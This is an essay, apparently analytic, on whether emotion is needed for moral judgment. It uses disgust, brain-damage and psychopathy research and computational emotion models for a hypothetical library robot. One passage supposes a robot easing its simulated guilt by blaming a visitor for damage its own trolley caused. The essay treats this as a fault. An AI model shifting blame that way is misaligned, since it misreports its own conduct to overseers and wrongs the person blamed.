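Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* On average, disgusted participants judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Disgust explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in judgments.

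The effect was 0.17 in the 31 published studies and 0.03 in the 19 unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected statistically for missing studies, the estimate fell to −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the methods may have caused disapproval as well as disgust. In one experiment, for example, participants filled in questionnaires at a filthy desk and may have been annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it.

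Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgments more than pictures or imagined scenes did. The best-known taste experiment, which had 57 participants, found that a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports a replication with 1,137 participants across 11 studies, which found little or no support for the theory that disgusting tastes have this effect. People who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had a neutral one, but not more harshly than those who had a sweet one.

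A newer meta-analysis of 101 studies, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), came to a different conclusion. It found an average effect of 0.40, or 0.30 for disgust that people felt at the time. Its tests showed no clear sign of publication bias, but it included only peer-reviewed studies, and Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect in unpublished ones. It also counted political and religious attitudes as moral outcomes, so its average covers a broader range of outcomes. Results varied widely between studies, and neither dirty surroundings nor cleaning tasks had a noticeable effect.

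People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 across data from 72,443 people. The correlation doesn't show that disgust causes harsher judgment. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more bad hygiene and therefore feel disgusted more often.

On balance, unrelated disgust probably biases moral judgment very little. But these experiments can't show that people judge without emotion, because participants in the comparison groups may still have been angry about the acts they were judging. An experiment by Goodwin and two colleagues supports the second premise. Participants considered a case in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their views about what was right depended more on which option they thought would do less harm than on how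 much disgust or sympathy they felt.

### People with damage to an emotional area of the brain

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports that six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results for people with other frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

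Patients with this damage judge most other dilemmas normally, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage. For example, they give ordinary answers about whether cheating on taxes is acceptable. This supports the first premise, at least for judgments about rules that don't involve seriously injuring someone with one's own hands.

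A second finding is a bigger problem for a robot that has to assign blame. In *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, as more permissible than other people did. In the library, such a patient might be lenient towards someone who set an alarm to annoy the readers if its battery died before it rang. MIT News links the result to the patients' inability to produce a normal emotional response. If that is right, emotion helps people take bad intentions seriously even when no harm results.

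The review of brain damage suggests another explanation, which is that these patients may have trouble considering anything they can't currently perceive, including other people's intentions. The damage affects more than emotion, so the studies can't easily show which loss changed the patients' judgments.

Measurements of skin sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, add to the evidence that emotion affects moral judgment. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma are less likely to approve of the harm, and that patients with the frontal damage don't show these responses before they approve of it. The paper concludes that emotions cause at least some moral judgments. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016)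 found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients were more aroused than other people and less often approved of sacrificing one person.

But weaker emotion can't be the whole explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, as though they were reacting too strongly. This is possibly because an insulting offer is a real event, whereas a dilemma is imaginary. The damage can dull people's emotions in general yet make them react more strongly to what happens around them.

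### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness and reduced guilt, remorse and empathy. If emotion were necessary for moral judgment, people with psychopathy should find it hard to tell right from wrong.

Early evidence seemed to support this. *Psychopaths and blame* describes research by James Blair that used Turiel's test for telling moral rules from conventions. Blair's small sample of psychopaths failed the test, but they did so by treating conventions like moral rules. They tended to say that no violation was acceptable, even if the authorities allowed it. People who don't care about harming others would not be expected to answer this way. Some may have wanted to look reformed, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of what they understood.

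Studies of moral dilemmas conflict on whether psychopathy affects people's decisions. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites four earlier studies that found no effect and three in which psychopathy made people more willing to sacrifice someone. Its own results suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people choose to do more than what they judge acceptable.

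*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that the differences may be hard to detect because standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without reacting to a victim's distress. When the researchers asked separately about frightening people, participants with strong psychopathic traits did judge differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an experiment that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what they thought society would accept. It suggests that people with psychopathic traits differ somewhat in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

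The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise. People with much weaker emotional responses still make moral judgments, and many of these are ordinary. But none of the groups lacked emotion altogether, and their judgments were most unusual in cases that involved bad intentions, severe harm or someone else's fear. A designer who leaves emotion out of a robot should test it on those cases.

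### Is a verdict without feeling a moral judgment?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz would say that such tests can't settle the matter. In *The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments* (2006), he argues that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment against it. By a sentiment he means a lasting disposition to have certain feelings, such as anger when others do the act and guilt when one does it oneself. A librarian who is too tired to feel angry can still judge that tearing up atlases is wrong, because on another day it would make her angry. Prinz thinks that someone who claimed killing was wrong but had no disposition to feel anything about it would be confused or insincere.

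Prinz's view can accommodate many judgments that people make without feeling emotion at the time. Experiments support it less than they once seemed to. Prinz helped run the original bitter-drink experiment, and if feelings were part of moral judgments, we might expect an added feeling to make the judgments harsher.

A defender of the robot could reply that a program can do much of what a sentiment does. It can keep a norm over time, object when others break it, restrict its own behaviour and change its verdict when the facts change. Prinz could answer that the robot resembles an anthropologist who knows exactly what a tribe forbids but doesn't share its morality. This may well be true of a library robot, but it hardly stops the robot from doing its job, because the robot's event judgments are about what a community demands, and an anthropologist can be right about that. The objection would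 matter more if people treated the robot's disapproval as its own moral view.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts from a similar worry in *Moral Appearances* (2010). If morality depends on emotions, robots that only follow rules would be like psychopaths, and therefore dangerous. But he points out that people can't observe each other's feelings directly and rely on how others appear. He concludes that robots could take part in moral life to some extent if they convincingly appeared to have emotions.

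The comparison with psychopaths is weaker than it sounds, because psychopathy seems to affect people's choices more than their judgments, and a robot's choices don't have to depend on guilt or fear. Its planner can treat a prohibition as absolute. The appeal to appearances is also a problem, because a robot that only looked sorry would invite trust that its future behaviour might not justify. When a friend looks sorry, her regret usually makes her behave differently afterwards. A robot's displays of emotion should therefore correspond to something in its program that affects its behaviour.

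### Programs that calculate emotions

Some researchers have built emotions into programs through appraisal, the evaluation of an event against goals and standards that produces an emotion. The best-known scheme comes from Ortony, Clore and Collins (1988), in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. For the visitor with the atlas, a robot that used it would go through these steps:

1. It compares the outcome with its goals. A torn atlas is undesirable for a robot that looks after books, so it registers distress.
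2. It compares the action with its standards. Tearing out a page violates one, so it registers disapproval.
3. It checks who was responsible. Disapproval of someone else's action produces reproach, and disapproval of its own would produce shame.
4. If the action it disapproves of also caused the distress, it combines the two into anger.

Reproach is stronger when an action is more blameworthy and less expected from that kind of person. A robot would therefore react more strongly to a librarian who tore out the map than to a small child who did, even if the damage had the same severity score. However, the scheme takes blameworthiness as an input, so the robot would first need another way to work out how far the visitor was to blame.

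Anger also depends on how much the outcome conflicts with the robot's goals. Two readers who block different aisles may be equally at fault, but the robot would be angrier with the one who blocked the aisle it needed. The extra anger may help the robot decide which obstacle to deal with first, but it is a poor reason to blame that reader more.

*EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes a program whose emotions change with its representation of a situation. This representation covers past events, their causes and what may happen next. The program repeatedly assesses how desirable and likely each outcome is, who caused it and whether anyone can still control it. An undesirable outcome produces fear if it might happen, anger if someone else caused it and guilt if the program itself caused it.

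Suppose a vase in the library has a value of 10, and the robot sees it wobble with a 0.3 chance of falling. If the intensity of an emotion is the value at stake multiplied by its likelihood, the robot's fear is 3. If the vase breaks because a visitor rushed past, the fear becomes anger with an intensity of 10. If the robot then discovers that its own trolley hit the shelf, the anger becomes guilt. A severity score would record only that a vase broke, whereas these emotions also determine whether the robot tries to catch the vase, speaks to the visitor or reports its own mistake. The program still has to decide who was responsible, which it could do with rules like Mao and Gratch's.

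EMA also models coping, or how people deal with their emotions. The program can act to change the situation or reinterpret it, for example by shifting the blame to someone else. Reinterpretation makes a simulated person more realistic, but it would be a serious fault in a robot that judges real people, since the robot could reduce its simulated guilt about the vase by blaming the visitor. A designer who used EMA in such a robot should let it cope only by acting.

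The third design applies only to the robot's own conduct. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An Ethical Adaptor*, gave a simulated military robot a variable called guilt, which works as follows:

1. Before the robot uses a weapon, it estimates the harm to civilians and their property.
2. Afterwards, it compares the actual harm with the estimate. If the harm was greater than expected, its guilt rises.
3. When guilt passes a threshold, the robot loses access to a class of weapons. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot may not use any.
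4. Guilt doesn't fall during a mission. Only people can reset it, after they have reviewed what happened.

A library robot could use the same procedure for less dangerous equipment, such as a loaded trolley. Suppose it expects 1 unit of damage per trip, and three trips cause 1, 4 and 3 units. Its guilt increases by the damage above what it expected, so it is 0 after the first trip, 3 after the second and 5 after the third. If the robot must drive slowly once its guilt passes 2 and stop carrying heavy loads once it passes 4, both restrictions now apply. If it had scored the severity of each accident separately, as 1, 4 and 3, it might have treated each one as too minor to require a change.

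The robot's guilt variable doesn't measure blame, because its formula compares harm with expectations regardless of who was at fault. Guilt would rise even if someone had loosened a wheel on the robot's trolley. This is sensible as a precaution, since a robot whose predictions keep failing should do less until someone finds out why.

| Variable | What it does that a severity score doesn't | Unemotional substitute |
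|---|---|---|
| Reproach | Reflects blameworthiness and what people expect of someone in that role | A degree of blame that takes roles into account |
| Anger in Ortony, Clore and Collins's scheme | Adds the damage to the robot's own goals | A separate list of setbacks |
| EMA's emotions | Change with new evidence and direct the robot's next action | Updated probabilities and a list of priorities |
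| Arkin and Ulam's guilt | Accumulates over time and restricts later actions | A running total of unexpected harm |

Every variable in the table has a substitute without an emotional name, which supports Malle and Scheutz's third premise. Calling the total "guilt" may also mislead people into thinking the robot feels sorry. But the designs include functions that a designer could easily forget, such as making a robot more cautious after it has caused harm.

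### Expressing a verdict with the right force

Malle and Scheutz think a robot's lack of emotion could cause trouble when it speaks. They imagine one that coldly says, "He deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting the child in the face." The verdict is correct, but it could upset the listener. People expect members of a community to follow its norms and to object to violations with appropriate concern or outrage. Someone who describes violence to a child in a flat voice may be breaking that norm or seem to have something wrong with them. Malle and Scheutz suggest that robots may need to scale how intensely they express a judgment. A robot could do this without having feelings, by choosing words and a tone that match the degree of blame it has calculated.

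A robot can also respond too harshly. Wen and Williams cite an experiment in which people liked robots less when the harshness of a robot's response didn't match the severity of the violation. They propose a formula for choosing a proportionate response, based on the idea that a rebuke threatens a person's "face" by making her look bad in front of others and appearing to control what she does.

The usefulness of a response is its moral value plus its social value:

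- moral value = the sum, over all observers, of |actual severity − severity the observer believes| − |actual severity − severity the response conveys|
- social value = −(the sum, over all observers, of how much the violator cares about that observer's opinion × the face threat of the response)

The vertical bars mean the absolute difference. The observers include the violator. A response has moral value if it gives people a more accurate sense of the violation's severity than they already had. It loses social value the more it embarrasses the violator in front of people whose opinion matters to her.

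Suppose a phone call in the reading room has a severity of 4, but the caller thinks it is only 1. Twelve other readers judge it correctly. The robot can choose a mild response that conveys a severity of 2, a fair one that conveys 4 or a harsh one that conveys 8, with face threats of 1, 3 and 8. The importance of each observer's opinion, including her own, is 0.5:

| Response | Total value in private | Total value in front of the readers |
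|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −23 − 6.5 = −29.5 |
| Fair | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 − 19.5 = −16.5 |
| Harsh | −1 − 4 = −5 | −49 − 52 = −101 |

The robot should take the caller aside and tell her fairly how serious the call is. This is sensible advice, but the mild public response does badly because the formula strangely assumes that all twelve readers would take the robot's polite understatement literally and come to see the violation as less serious. Most people know that "Would you mind taking that outside?" can be a firm request.

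An extended version subtracts a further penalty for dishonesty, which would make understatement even less attractive. The penalty could be higher for a robot teacher than for a tour guide. Moral and social value are also measured in different units, so someone has to decide how much embarrassment is worth one point of accuracy.

Wen and Williams call their model naive and use it mainly to identify what is missing. It treats all observers alike, although correcting the violator may matter more than correcting a bystander. A victim may welcome support or resent a robot that speaks for her. People who have unknowingly broken the same norm may also feel embarrassed. The formula also adds the same amount of face threat for each extra observer, but going from two observers to twelve probably matters much more than going from 102 to 112.

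The formula ignores the good that face threat may sometimes do. A victim may feel better when someone openly criticises the person who hurt her, and in Confucian ethics a rebuke can help people develop a sense of shame that improves their character. But if the formula rewarded embarrassment too much, the robot would look for chances to shame people in public. Wen and Williams also worry that robots objecting to violations could become tools of surveillance or state oppression, which no adjustment to the formula would prevent.

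The model also bases its response on how severe the violation is rather than on how much the person is to blame. If two phones ring equally loudly, it recommends the same rebuke for someone who forgot to silence hers and someone who left it on to annoy people. A designer could fix this by replacing the actual severity with the robot's judgment of blame. The observers' beliefs would then also have to be about blame.
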